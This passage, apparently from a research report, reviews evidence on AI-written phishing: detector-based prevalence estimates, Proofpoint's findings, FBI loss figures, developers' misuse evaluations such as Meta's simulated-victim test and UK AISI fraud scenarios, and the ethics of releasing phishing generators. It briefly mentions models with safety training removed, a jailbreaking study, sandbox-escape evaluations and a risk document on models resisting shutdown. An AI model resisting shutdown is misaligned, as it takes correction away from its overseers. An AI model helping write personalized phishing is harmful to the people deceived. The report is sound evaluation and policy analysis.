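A small uncertainty about false alarms can halve the estimate when the detector flags few emails, but it barely matters when the detector flags half of them. In that case, the emails it misses are the larger problem.

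Researchers can estimate f quite well by running the detector on phishing from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, since people wrote nearly all of it. This estimate becomes less reliable over time, because people now pick up phrases from AI and use it to correct their grammar. Estimating d is harder, because nobody knows which models criminals use or how much they edit the results. Very short messages also give a detector little text to analyze. They are common in business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, often in a message of a few lines.

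The highest widely cited estimate is that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use. Chen and colleagues also take this figure from an industry report. According to ITPro, the software company Kaseya cited "industry research" that put the figure at 83%, probably the same number rounded, and concluded that AI-generated phishing "became the baseline" in 2025.

If 82.6% is the uncorrected share of emails that a detector flagged, the detector must catch at least 82.6% of AI-written emails, unless it wrongly flags more than 82.6% of human-written ones. Some detectors may be that good. But "signs of AI use" is a much looser standard than AI authorship. A criminal might write an email and have a model translate it, or paste an old template into a message with an AI-generated logo. Both emails could count as showing signs of AI use, though AI produced the wording only in the first.

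Estimates of AI's share of phishing also depend on which emails are analyzed and how they are counted. A security company analyzes the messages its own products collect, which may not resemble phishing in general. If one campaign sends a million variations of an AI-written message, counting messages will give AI a far larger share than counting campaigns would.

Little academic work examines AI-written phishing in real attacks. Chen and colleagues survey 56 papers, but their overview lists only one as a study of messages in the wild, a 2025 Internet Measurement Conference paper on business email compromise. In most of the others, researchers generate phishing themselves, test detectors on it or study how people respond.

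AI probably now writes or edits a substantial amount of phishing, since most office workers have access to AI writing tools and criminals are unlikely to be an exception. But the 82.6% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Proofpoint and "AI slop"

On December 4, 2026, the email security company Proofpoint published *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, which disagrees with most of the industry's warnings. It notes claims that AI makes attackers better at social engineering and email campaigns, but calls the reality "much sloppier".

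Selena Larson, a researcher at the company, had made the same argument at a conference in Dublin three weeks earlier. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports her main phishing example, a criminal group that Proofpoint tracks as TA4903. The group impersonates US government bodies and used to write sophisticated lures. Since it began using AI, its emails often haven't matched their subject lines and attachments, and some have had no text. The fake websites it builds with AI coding tools tend to be simple and look alike, which makes them easier to recognize.

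This is informative because it compares the same attackers before and after they adopted AI. Uplift is the difference between the two, and it appears to be negative for the quality of TA4903's lures. None of the click experiments could have found this, because their researchers wanted the emails to work and would presumably have noticed a blank one. A criminal who sends thousands of messages may not check any of them.

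The evidence is only a few examples. Coker's account gives no count of good and bad AI-written emails, and no click rates from before and after the change. The group may also have changed its staff or targets. The examples are probably sloppier than AI-written phishing in general, because analysts easily recognize AI when it leaves a message blank, while a competent AI-written email looks like any other competent email.

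Larson also argued that perfect grammar can make a lure less believable, since real people make mistakes. This is plausible for a hurried note from a colleague but less so for a notice from a bank. Coker reports no test of the claim. If Larson is right, realism scores based on polished language would be higher for the less believable emails.

Sloppy phishing can still be profitable, so TA4903's worse emails don't necessarily mean that it made a mistake by adopting AI. In Heiding and colleagues' profit model, AI saves so much time that, at the global wage and middle conversion rate, about 94% of its messages could be useless before its hourly profit fell to the expert's (a new calculation). This calculation leaves out the harm that bad messages do to an attacker, for example by alerting security staff to the rest of the campaign.

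### The same company's other message

Proofpoint sells protection against phishing, and its marketing gives a different impression of AI. In a brochure, Proofpoint (2026) says that attackers used to rely on predictable templates and can now personalize an attack for every victim, then presents its own AI system as part of the answer. On November 13, the day Coker's article appeared, TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions* covered a Proofpoint survey under a headline about AI letting criminals operate at a scale "we've never seen before".

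The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an example Proofpoint gave to support this view. One attacker contacted more than 30 real estate agents at the same firm. Each message came from a different account and asked about a different property in different words, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting.

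The article correctly says that generative AI can do this kind of work in seconds, but it offers no direct evidence that AI wrote the messages. The human expert at TU Braunschweig spent seven minutes on a spear-phishing email. At that rate, one person could have written 30 in three and a half hours, a reasonable amount of time for a criminal who hoped to divert the payment for a house. The example shows tailored phishing on a modest scale, and AI is a likely explanation but not the only one.

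Proofpoint's two messages can both be true. Some criminals may use AI carelessly while others use it well, and AI can increase the volume of attacks without improving them. Larson's assessment deserves some extra weight because it undercuts her employer's sales pitch. But she also told the conference that defense will remain the same whether or not attackers use AI, which suits the commercial interests of a company with established products.

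### What attackers use AI for

Microsoft's other findings are closer to Larson's view. In the April 2026 post that repeated the 54% figure, Microsoft also observed that a person typically still runs the attack, while AI helps to research targets, write lures, produce malware and sort stolen data. Sophos (2026), in the English edition of its report, also finds that AI has changed the speed of attacks more than their fundamentals.

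Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* covers the year to June 2026. According to a Microsoft employee's summary (2026), AI itself still coordinates few attacks, and people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions. The summary also describes how quickly this is changing. In late 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had helped to coordinate, and in July 2026 researchers documented the first automated ransomware extortion attack.

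In the related intrusions Microsoft saw, attackers consistently got in through outdated software on systems exposed to the internet, without needing to deceive anyone. Phishing may therefore not be the main way AI increases cybercrime. An attacker whose AI can find and exploit software flaws may have less use for a convincing email.

Phishing is still important, however. The takeaways from the 2026 report on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) list people as a heavily exploited way into organizations. They describe phishing and impersonation as still effective, with AI changing "their speed, scale, and personalization", but give no click rate for AI-written messages.

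### Counting attacks

The number of phishing emails Microsoft detected fell by about 8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 8.3 billion (Cybersecurity Dive) to 7.6 billion (KnowBe4, *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*), although we might expect more phishing if AI makes it cheaper. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise at the end of the third quarter.

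The disruption of Tycoon2FA by Microsoft, Europol and other partners explains at least part of the spring decline better than a change in criminals' use of AI, which probably didn't fall in the spring and jump in September. Tycoon2FA was a subscription service that supplied criminals with tools for stealing logins. Microsoft estimates that at its peak the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked each month. One police operation can therefore change the totals by more than a gradual effect of AI would.

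The totals are also hard to interpret, because the 62% and the 8.3 billion seem to count different things. Microsoft's post attributes tens of millions of emails a month to Tycoon2FA. That would be less than 4% of the monthly total, since 8.3 billion emails a quarter is nearly 2.8 billion a month.

Attackers can also move to channels that email figures don't cover. KnowBe4 relays that while email phishing fell in the second quarter, phishing through Microsoft's workplace chat service, Teams, rose by 19% from March to April, 1% in May and 10% in June, a total increase of about a third.

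### Breaches and losses

Losses matter most to victims, but they are the hardest outcome to connect to AI. Of the breaches Microsoft investigated for its 2025 report, 28% began with phishing or other social engineering and 18% with unpatched web systems. Business email compromise made up only 2% of the threats Microsoft observed but was the outcome of 21% of attacks, ahead of ransomware at 16%. These figures show that deceiving people is still a productive way to attack a company, but they don't separate AI-written messages from others.

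The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center does ask about AI, or at least counts it. The Hacker News gives its figures for 2025.

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving AI | More than 22,000 | Nearly $900 million | About $41,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | About $3.05 billion | About $123,000 |

The averages are new calculations. A fraudster can use AI for business email compromise, so the rows may overlap, and adding them could count some losses twice.

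The $900 million covers all fraud in which AI came up, including fraud unrelated to phishing. Chen and colleagues cite reported losses of just over $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. If the two figures are comparable, phishing accounted for little more than 1% of the AI-related losses.

That could be far too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a fluent email gives them no reason to suspect anything. A cloned voice or fake video is much more likely to make someone think of AI. Many victims also never complain to the FBI, and a login stolen by phishing may lead to a loss months later that nobody connects to the email. But some victims may blame AI for a deception that a person carried out without it.

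Even a perfect count of losses from AI-written phishing wouldn't show how much AI had added, since human-written emails might have deceived some of the same people. Suppose AI-written emails did cause $10.3 million in losses, the criminals would otherwise have sent the same number of human-written emails, and losses rise in proportion to clicks. The amount due to AI then depends on which experiment is used to compare click rates for the two kinds of email.

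| Human-written baseline | Click rates (AI, human) | Losses due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues' control email | 54%, 12% | $8.0 million |
| Bethany and colleagues' communications professional | 12.2%, 10.9% | $1.1 million |
| Heiding and colleagues' experts | 54%, 54% | About zero |

If the baseline were the expert at TU Braunschweig, the answer would be negative, because that expert's emails did better than the AI's. The assumption that criminals would have sent as many messages without AI is also doubtful. If AI mainly saves time, they would have sent fewer, and AI would be responsible for more of the loss than the table suggests. An increase in complaints over several years couldn't settle this either, because victims are becoming more aware of AI while criminals are using it more.

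### Whether field data bear out the experiments

Field observation confirms that attackers use AI to write phishing, as the experiments assumed, but it can't yet show whether the emails persuade more people. The one widely quoted click rate for real attacks actually comes from an experiment. The TA4903 case suggests that AI doesn't make the emails more persuasive, but it includes no click data. It doesn't refute the experiments, because they measured what AI can do when competent people operate it, but it does suggest that an average criminal will get less out of the same model than a research team.

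The prediction that AI saves attackers time has somewhat better support. Microsoft, Sophos and Larson all describe AI as making attackers faster, and careless, high-volume phishing is what we would expect from people who value speed over quality. But nobody has published how many hours a criminal group spent per victim before and after adopting AI. The available counts of emails and losses can't replace that data because too many other causes affect them.

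## How AI developers and public bodies test models for phishing

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before they have field data on its use. Academic experiments can measure how well AI-written phishing works in general, but a developer needs to know whether a particular model adds enough risk to justify delaying it, restricting access or adding protections such as monitoring.

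A developer's test has to be quick and repeatable, and it has to compare the model with ones criminals can already use. It also has to separate capability from refusal. A model that refuses to write phishing may still be able to do it, so testing the released version may measure little besides its refusals. To measure capability, developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Testing that version matters most when anyone can download the model, because users can then remove the safety training themselves.

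### Meta's simulated victim

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind, which Meta ran on its downloadable Llama 3 models. A language model invented the victims, giving each an occupation, interests and a cultural background. The model under test then talked with another model playing the victim, trying to build rapport and get the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. An LLM judge scored 250 of these conversations for each of five models. Unlike the click experiments, the test covers the exchange after the first message.

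Four people checked the judge's work by rating ten conversations from each model, without knowing which model they were reading. On a scale from 1 (very poor persuasion) to 5 (excellent), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B (the largest Llama) 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. With so few conversations, the gap between the first two could easily be chance.

The judge's scores correlated strongly with the human ratings (r = 0.89), but it isn't clear whether this figure was calculated from individual conversations or from the five models' averages. With 50 conversations, the 95% interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.94. With five averages, it would run from 0.04 to 0.99, which is too wide to be informative.

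The four people graded the attacker but weren't targets themselves, so the check can't show whether a real person would have opened the attachment. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people, but defend the method as fast, cheap and standardized.

Meta concludes that Llama 3 could help scale up "moderately convincing" spear phishing, but is unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available. Its summary calls Llama 3 405B similar to GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2 72B, a downloadable Chinese model. The detailed results are more favorable to Meta, because the judge found both of those models significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B. Refusals can't explain Llama's lower score, because Meta tested its helpful-only version.

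The comparison with Qwen is more useful than the one with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-4 Turbo and close a fraudster's account, but nobody can monitor or cut off a model running on the fraudster's own computer, so two equally persuasive models can carry different risks. Because Qwen was already free to download and scored higher, the test gives some support to Meta's conclusion, at least for the models of mid-2024.

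*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on these models, reports that the judge counted 24% of attempts by the 70B model as successful, but only 14% of attempts by the much larger 405B model. If each model had 250 conversations, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The smaller model may have been more persuasive, or its style may have happened to suit the simulated victim. The second possibility raises a doubt about the test, because the ranking might then not hold for people.

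### What later tests changed

CyberSecEval 4 kept the phishing simulation and, according to Meta, its main addition was AutoPatchBench, which tests whether an AI agent can repair security flaws in software. The UK AI Security Institute's testing toolkit offers a version, also called *CyberSecEval 4*, that includes the phishing conversations. It also has newer tests of malware analysis and threat intelligence, so most of the suite's additions concern defense.

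Meta's instructions for the test, *Spear Phishing*, let whoever runs it choose the judge. Scores from different organizations are therefore hard to compare, since two judges in Heiding and colleagues' study differed widely on the same emails.

The UK institute has also built a test of how much useful help models give a would-be fraudster, described in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). Police and policy experts helped design scenarios on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, a form of business email compromise. Each scenario ran through six stages, from planning to scaling up, and the full test produced 20,088 graded responses from 14 models.

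A language model graded each response from 1 to 6 on two scales. One measured whether the response contained material ready to use in an attack, and the other measured whether it gave more than a web search would. The figures in the middle row below were calculated by subtraction.

| Score | Ready-to-use material | Information beyond a web search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (refusal, or generic content) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
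| 3 (a draft to refine, or faster than manual research) | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 to 6 (usable as it stands, or detailed guidance) | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the information current models provide gives "relatively minimal uplift" unless the user makes extensive efforts to defeat their safeguards. The first column supports this better than the second, where almost a third of responses scored above basic search results. A quarter of them organized information more efficiently than manual research. In Heiding and colleagues' profit model, AI's advantage over a human expert comes from saving time, so even this modest help could be valuable to an attacker.

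The averages also depend on which models the institute chose. More than half of the listed configurations are versions of Anthropic's Claude with different reasoning settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the least help of any model. A criminal would choose the most helpful model rather than an average one. Further tuning had removed the safety training from two of the models. Of their responses, 22.5% scored 4 or higher for ready-to-use material, four times the overall share.

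The study had no comparison group working without AI, which Mai and colleagues list as a limitation. Instead, experts estimated what an ordinary search would find. The models in the study gave much the same help whether the request appeared to come from an unskilled individual or an organized group. The uplift may still differ, because an answer with much that is new to a beginner may contain nothing new to a professional.

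Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a broader criticism in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. According to Mai and colleagues' summary, testing only what a model can do may misjudge risk because it leaves out lower costs, easier entry for attackers and greater scale. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a related approach, which estimates how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack.

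For phishing, this approach would give little weight to small improvements in writing. At TU Braunschweig, models wrote a tailored email for a few cents, compared with seven minutes of an expert's time. Writing that already costs so little can't get much cheaper, and other stages of an attack cost more. A model that could hold the conversation that follows the email, or move stolen money, would therefore matter more than one with a higher realism score.

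### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

Companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Version 2, published in April 2025, removed persuasion.

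Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI writes that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions.

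Ordinary phishing clearly isn't severe enough to meet the threshold. Reported US losses from business email compromise were about $3.05 billion in 2025, or 3% of even $100 billion. Phishing is more likely to meet the net-new criterion, which also covers harms that weren't previously possible at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same kind of attacker. A framework built around catastrophes can therefore exclude phishing even if AI makes it much cheaper. However, OpenAI notes that its wider safeguards address many harms below the threshold.

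OpenAI's stated alternatives are mostly about politics. Its announcement mentions rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Only the investigations are obviously relevant to phishing, and they find abuse after release rather than measuring a model's ability beforehand.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected specifically to the removal, although others welcomed the framework's clearer categories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* as part of a wider downgrading of key risks. The objection has some merit for phishing, because a company has less reason to test regularly for something that can't change its release decision.

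OpenAI's framework still covers some deception under "long-range autonomy", which the company now studies as a research category. The term means a model's ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including social engineering where necessary. The category doesn't have the capability thresholds that apply to tracked categories.

The September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, lists cybersecurity evaluations that cover finding and exploiting software flaws, analyzing programs without their source code, escaping restricted environments and attacking simulated networks. None of them produces a phishing score. The card also reports that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor, but that result doesn't measure how well the model could deceive someone.

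OpenAI writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, a practice it says parallels Anthropic's policy. Both companies also publish accounts of misuse they have detected, which Mai and colleagues cite as evidence that criminals use AI in phishing and related fraud. A developer can learn from these accounts which safeguards failed, but they don't measure how much the model added to what the criminals could already do.

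### Manipulation as a tracked risk

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level, its term for a threshold of concern, for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists both manipulation and cyberattacks as misuse risks.

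Google DeepMind (2026) has tested this with human participants. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two versions of AI steering, one of them explicit. They then measured attitudes again and observed participants' behavior. This design is stronger than Meta's simulation because it measures changes in real people.

A test of how well a model shifts opinions doesn't measure its skill at phishing, because a phishing message doesn't need to change anyone's convictions. A recipient who believes that the IT department sent it may do as asked. A model could therefore be excellent at phishing and unremarkable at shifting opinions. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory, so the level is a weak basis for predicting what the company would do about a high score.

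The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also covers harmful manipulation. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the chairs' statement. Its safety chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that these providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

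Phishing could come under either of the last two items on the list, though it isn't named. A company that follows the code has to assess manipulation even if its own framework doesn't track persuasion. Each company decides whether the risk is acceptable and adds safeguards until it is, so two companies could get the same phishing result and reach different decisions.

### The missing trial

No published randomized trial seems to have compared phishing by novices with and without an AI system. Like the click experiments, Google DeepMind's study randomized the targets rather than the attackers, so it can't show how much AI helps an attacker.

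Wan and colleagues ran an uplift study on hacking. They gave 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have improved the second attempt, or fatigue could have worsened it. The results also don't apply to phishing, which needs quite different skills.

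The closest study of phishing is *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025). It involved 30 first-year students from outside computing and electrical engineering, with no experience of phishing or web development. Fifteen could use only AI tools, and the others only the internet. The paper reports that task completion was 400% higher with AI and that the work took 57% less time. It describes the study as a controlled laboratory investigation, but that doesn't necessarily mean students were randomly assigned to the two groups.

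The paper also reports an 11.6-fold gain in productivity, which follows from its other figures. A 400% increase means five times the output, and producing that in 43% of the time makes the rate of output 11.6 times higher.

In groups this small, a fivefold increase could well be luck if completion rose from one student in 15 to five, but almost certainly not if it rose from three to all 15. The study also measured only whether students finished the task, not whether their messages would deceive anyone. And because the AI group had to rely on AI alone, the comparison doesn't quite reflect the situation of an attacker, who can use AI and a search engine together.

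This gap weakens both claims that models help attackers and claims that they don't. A novice may lack the skill that researchers bring to a model, and even the criminal group TA4903 seems to have got worse at writing lures after adopting AI. But a test that finds little help in single responses could miss what a patient beginner achieves over a week. A useful trial could be fairly small. With about 95 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 40% to 60%.

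### From a score to a release decision

There appears to be no published threshold for using phishing scores to decide whether to release a model. Meta based its conclusion about Llama 3 on a comparison with rival models rather than on a score fixed in advance, so the baseline changes with each new release.

OpenAI uses a firmer rule in its biology tests. The company compares a model's score on 322 virology questions with a threshold of 31%, based on what a strong human expert achieves. Astra scored 56%. An internal safety group weighs all the evidence, so exceeding the threshold isn't decisive. But the threshold is public, and exceeding it creates a presumption that the company has to address. The framework also defines dangerous help to novices relative to tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't change as models improve.

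OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other developer. This exception applies the idea of marginal risk, but it covers only the tracked categories, which don't include persuasion.

A comparable rule for phishing might require stronger safeguards if novices using a new model obtained twice as many passwords per hour of work in an authorized exercise as similar people using the tools of 2021. The factor of two is only an illustration. Justifying a threshold would require an estimate of how much extra fraud would follow, and neither the simulated conversations nor the graded responses provide one.

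## What phishing researchers released and what they withheld

Researchers who build a phishing generator usually have to decide separately whether to release the code, prompts, generated messages and participant data, because the risks differ. The code can let someone else run the whole process, while the prompts, the written instructions given to a model, cover only the writing. Criminals can use the generated messages as templates, but defenders can also use them to test their filters. Releasing participant data mainly risks the privacy of the people studied.

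The table shows what five research teams did with each kind of material, based on their own statements.

| Study | Code | Prompts | Generated messages | Participant data | Access on request | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Withheld | Printed | Generic emails printed | Withheld | Code, for vetted institutions and academics | Misuse, privacy |
| Heiding and colleagues | Withheld | Final writing prompt withheld, detection prompts printed | A few examples printed | Confidential | Help with replication | Misuse |
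| Francia and colleagues | Analysis code promised | Printed, with blanks for personal details | Altered examples printed, more promised | De-identified ratings promised | None mentioned | Transparency, limited by privacy and misuse |
| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | Not covered in its ethics statement | Sent to three AI companies | Short excerpts printed | No identifying information released | None mentioned | To help the companies improve their safeguards |
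| Chen and colleagues | Analysis code released | Not mentioned | Some samples withheld | No participants | None mentioned | Misuse |

Researchers concerned about misuse made opposite decisions about releasing their prompts. Czybik et al. and Francia et al. published the prompts they used to generate their emails, while Heiding et al. withheld theirs.

### Printed prompts, withheld code

The code from the TU Braunschweig experiment takes an email address and produces a phishing email tailored to its owner. Czybik and colleagues did not publish it because they think it has few benign uses and criminals could readily exploit it. Official security institutions and academics doing related research can request it, but they must go through an ethical review and accept a confidentiality agreement. The researchers did publish the prompts so that others could assess the study and try them on their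 own data.

Withholding the code protects people only if attackers would struggle to write it themselves, and the researchers give conflicting views on whether they would. They call the workflow "straightforward to implement" in their discussion and assume that attackers could carry out such attacks with limited preparation, but they write in the ethics appendix that keeping the code private ensures that similar attacks require "notable effort".

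Both views may be partly right, for different attackers. The paper names the model used at each stage and prints the instructions it was given, so a competent programmer already has much of what the code contains. Withholding the code therefore mostly hinders people who can't program, although coding agents have made that obstacle smaller.

The printed prompts are also not enough to fully reproduce the study. The researchers trained their email-writing model further on invented examples, because small models often produced poorly structured emails without that training. They offer access to the code but don't mention the trained model. Another team running the same prompts on the standard model could get worse emails and wrongly conclude that the published click rate was too high.

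The claim that the code has few benign uses is harder to accept. The researchers used it in security training, and they recommend that other organizations include personalized phishing in theirs. A company following this advice would need something like the withheld code, but its security team might not qualify for access. The researchers' other argument, that the likely harm of a public release outweighs its benefits, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the benefits being small.

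The researchers had a stronger reason for withholding the participant data. It included profiles of employees who had never agreed to take part, and publishing them would have broken the study's data protection agreements. The researchers also promised to delete all personal data at the end of the study, so none would be left to share later.

### Withheld code and prompt

Heiding and colleagues built a tool that covers more of an attack, since it also sends the emails and records who clicks. They withheld its source code and the final version of the prompt used to write the emails, citing the potential misuse of both.

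Withholding the prompts fits the stated reason better than printing them would have. The final prompt is over 2,000 characters long and came out of extensive testing, so publishing it would have saved an attacker some of the 260 hours spent developing the tool. The researchers don't break down that total, so it isn't clear how much of it went into the prompt.

The researchers published more of the defensive work. The paper prints all the prompts from the large phishing detection test, which would do little to help someone write phishing emails. It also shows one AI-written email and a shortened personal profile, both about a member of the research team, so readers can see what the tool produces without learning anything about a participant.

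Because of this caution, other researchers can't repeat the test. Heiding and colleagues describe their purpose as setting a benchmark for what language models could do in 2024, and a benchmark is most useful when others can run it on later models. Suppose another team recruits similar volunteers and tests a 2026 model with its own prompt, and 65% of recipients click. The increase from 54% could be due to the model, the prompt or both.

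The researchers offer "any further assistance we can offer" to people who want to replicate the study. Unlike Czybik and colleagues, they don't specify who qualifies, what conditions apply or whether the help could include the code. This informal offer depends on their continuing interest and goodwill. They also refer readers to a section of the paper for the steps they took to make replication possible, but that section is mostly about future research and defenses.

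Both teams offered access when they published, so neither paper could report how many people later requested or received it. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether controlled access gives other researchers what they need or whether hardly anyone uses it.

### A prompt with blanks

Francia and colleagues list "prompts that are ready-to-use" among the materials they don't release, because these would make real attacks easier. They then print the prompt from their study, with blanks for the recipient's details, and the model's settings.

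This prompt differs little from a ready-to-use one. In the study, software filled in the blanks automatically for each participant. An attacker would have to find the details first, but any prompt for personalized phishing requires that. A better defense of the decision would be that the prompt adds little to what an ordinary chatbot user could write. Francia and colleagues argue instead that the remaining risk is worth taking because the study helps defenders understand which personal details persuade people.

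The researchers set clearer limits on releasing personal data. They promise to release materials including their analysis code, de-identified ratings, the survey, the consent form and eight altered example emails beyond the four in the paper. They will provide a link when the paper is published. The materials will leave out names, workplaces, original messages and written answers. Outsiders will be able to check whether more personal detail made emails more convincing, but not the analysis of age and gender or how the researchers classified people's explanations.

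### Sample messages and warnings to AI companies

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that they release their datasets and code. They later describe a narrower release, consisting of analysis code, detector settings and lists of the datasets they used. They withheld some phishing samples that they had produced by following methods from earlier studies, and they write that they release no working attack systems.

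Some of the withheld samples are phishing messages that a program had reworded. In the researchers' tests, phishing detectors caught different messages depending on the rewording method, even when the original messages were the same. Such samples could be more useful to an attacker than ordinary phishing, which supports withholding them. They would also be especially useful for improving detectors, but the statement includes no way for detector developers to apply for them.

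Other researchers have considered generated messages worth sharing. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* describes SpearMail, a dataset of 14,672 AI-written spear-phishing emails, as useful for comparing detection methods. The emails draw on 681 public profiles, or about 22 emails per profile. A finished email is less dangerous than a generator because it suits only one recipient and takes more work to adapt for another, but it may reveal something about that recipient.

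*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* instead shared its prompts and a description of its method with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so that the companies could strengthen their safeguards. Similarly, security researchers often tell a manufacturer privately about software flaws so that it can fix them.

The approach suits models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can change its safeguards for every user at once. But two of the five models in the study, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, are available to download, and neither company could have changed the copies that people already had. Meta also isn't among the companies the researchers list.

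According to the same ethics statement, the study releases no identifying information, and language models wrote all of the example emails. Model-written emails can still include identifying information, though, because the models worked from the posts of 200 real Instagram users. An email could contain a real person's hobby, hometown or family news.

In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) generated messages for more than 600 British members of Parliament. According to Czybik and colleagues, none of the messages were sent to their intended recipients. In the abstract, Hazell calls language models dual-use and asks for more research into preventing misuse, but doesn't announce a release of code, prompts or messages.

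### An earlier release: SNAP_R

Researchers published phishing generators before modern chatbots existed. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, John Seymour and Philip Tully presented SNAP_R, a program that wrote phishing posts aimed at particular Twitter users, and released its code. Francia and colleagues cite a later workshop paper by the pair as showing that automated messages based on information about the target could support large campaigns.

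Security researchers have published a working phishing generator, SNAP_R, but its release is poor evidence about the consequences of publishing one. A lack of known criminal use would not show that the release was harmless, because criminals would have had no reason to disclose that they used it, and victims would have seen only a post with a link. SNAP_R is also a weak comparison for current systems, because it generated short posts for one social network with a much less capable model. A generator built on a 2026 model could be more dangerous, but releasing it might add less to what attackers can already do, since anyone can now get fluent text from a chatbot.

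### What conferences and ethics guidelines ask for

USENIX Security, the conference that published Czybik and colleagues' paper, asks authors to discuss the ethics of their work and state which research materials they will share. To make results easier to check, it expects them to share materials by default and justify anything they withhold. Researchers can still argue for withholding materials they believe are dangerous.

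For a phishing generator, the ethics and open-science requirements conflict. Czybik and colleagues use the arguments in their ethics appendix to justify the exceptions in their open-science appendix. Under such a rule, researchers must state their reasons, but those reasons can still be inconsistent. The paper passed review despite its conflicting views on how hard the attack is to copy.

Many security researchers also refer to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on information technology that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It has four principles:

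- Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, which usually requires their informed consent.
- Beneficence means minimizing harm and weighing it against the expected benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it.
- Respect for law and public interest covers legal compliance, openness and accountability.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* applies three of the four principles and leaves out justice. Justice is relevant to publishing a generator because the researchers gain a publication and defenders may gain knowledge, while any resulting fraud harms people who had no part in the decision. The principles include no method for weighing these interests, so two careful teams could apply all four and still disagree about releasing the same code.

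In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) usually has to approve research with human participants. Three of the studies in the table had this approval for their work with volunteers. The institutions behind the TU Braunschweig experiment have no IRB, and Czybik and colleagues say this is common in Europe. They obtained approval from the data protection officers of both institutions, and the university's security officer and administration reviewed the design. The personnel council, an elected body that represents employees, approved the phishing training and agreed that it could be mandatory.

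### Consent, deception and compulsory training

A click experiment works best when people don't know they are in one, which conflicts with informed consent. The three studies that tested emails written for their own participants handled this conflict differently.

Heiding and colleagues decided with the IRB to deceive their volunteers about the phishing. They also didn't mention that they would disguise the sender's address. Afterwards they advised participants on reducing their personal information online. They report that no participant complained and several were grateful.

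The absence of complaints is reassuring, but it doesn't show what people would have agreed to beforehand. According to the paper, the initial briefing described emails based on information the volunteers provided, but the tool also searched the web for more about them. Unless the sign-up description mentioned those searches, some volunteers may not have consented to everything the researchers did.

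Phishing training was compulsory for employees at TU Braunschweig, and Czybik and colleagues didn't seek individual consent for their study. They justify this exception under the Menlo Report's principle of beneficence, arguing that the study added very little risk. The university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway, and the researchers read every personalized email before it went out, removing four.

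The argument is persuasive for the emails but less so for the preparation. Searching the web for information about 4,010 employees and having a model write a profile of each added a risk that ordinary training wouldn't have. The researchers reduced this risk by processing and storing the profiles on their own secured computers.

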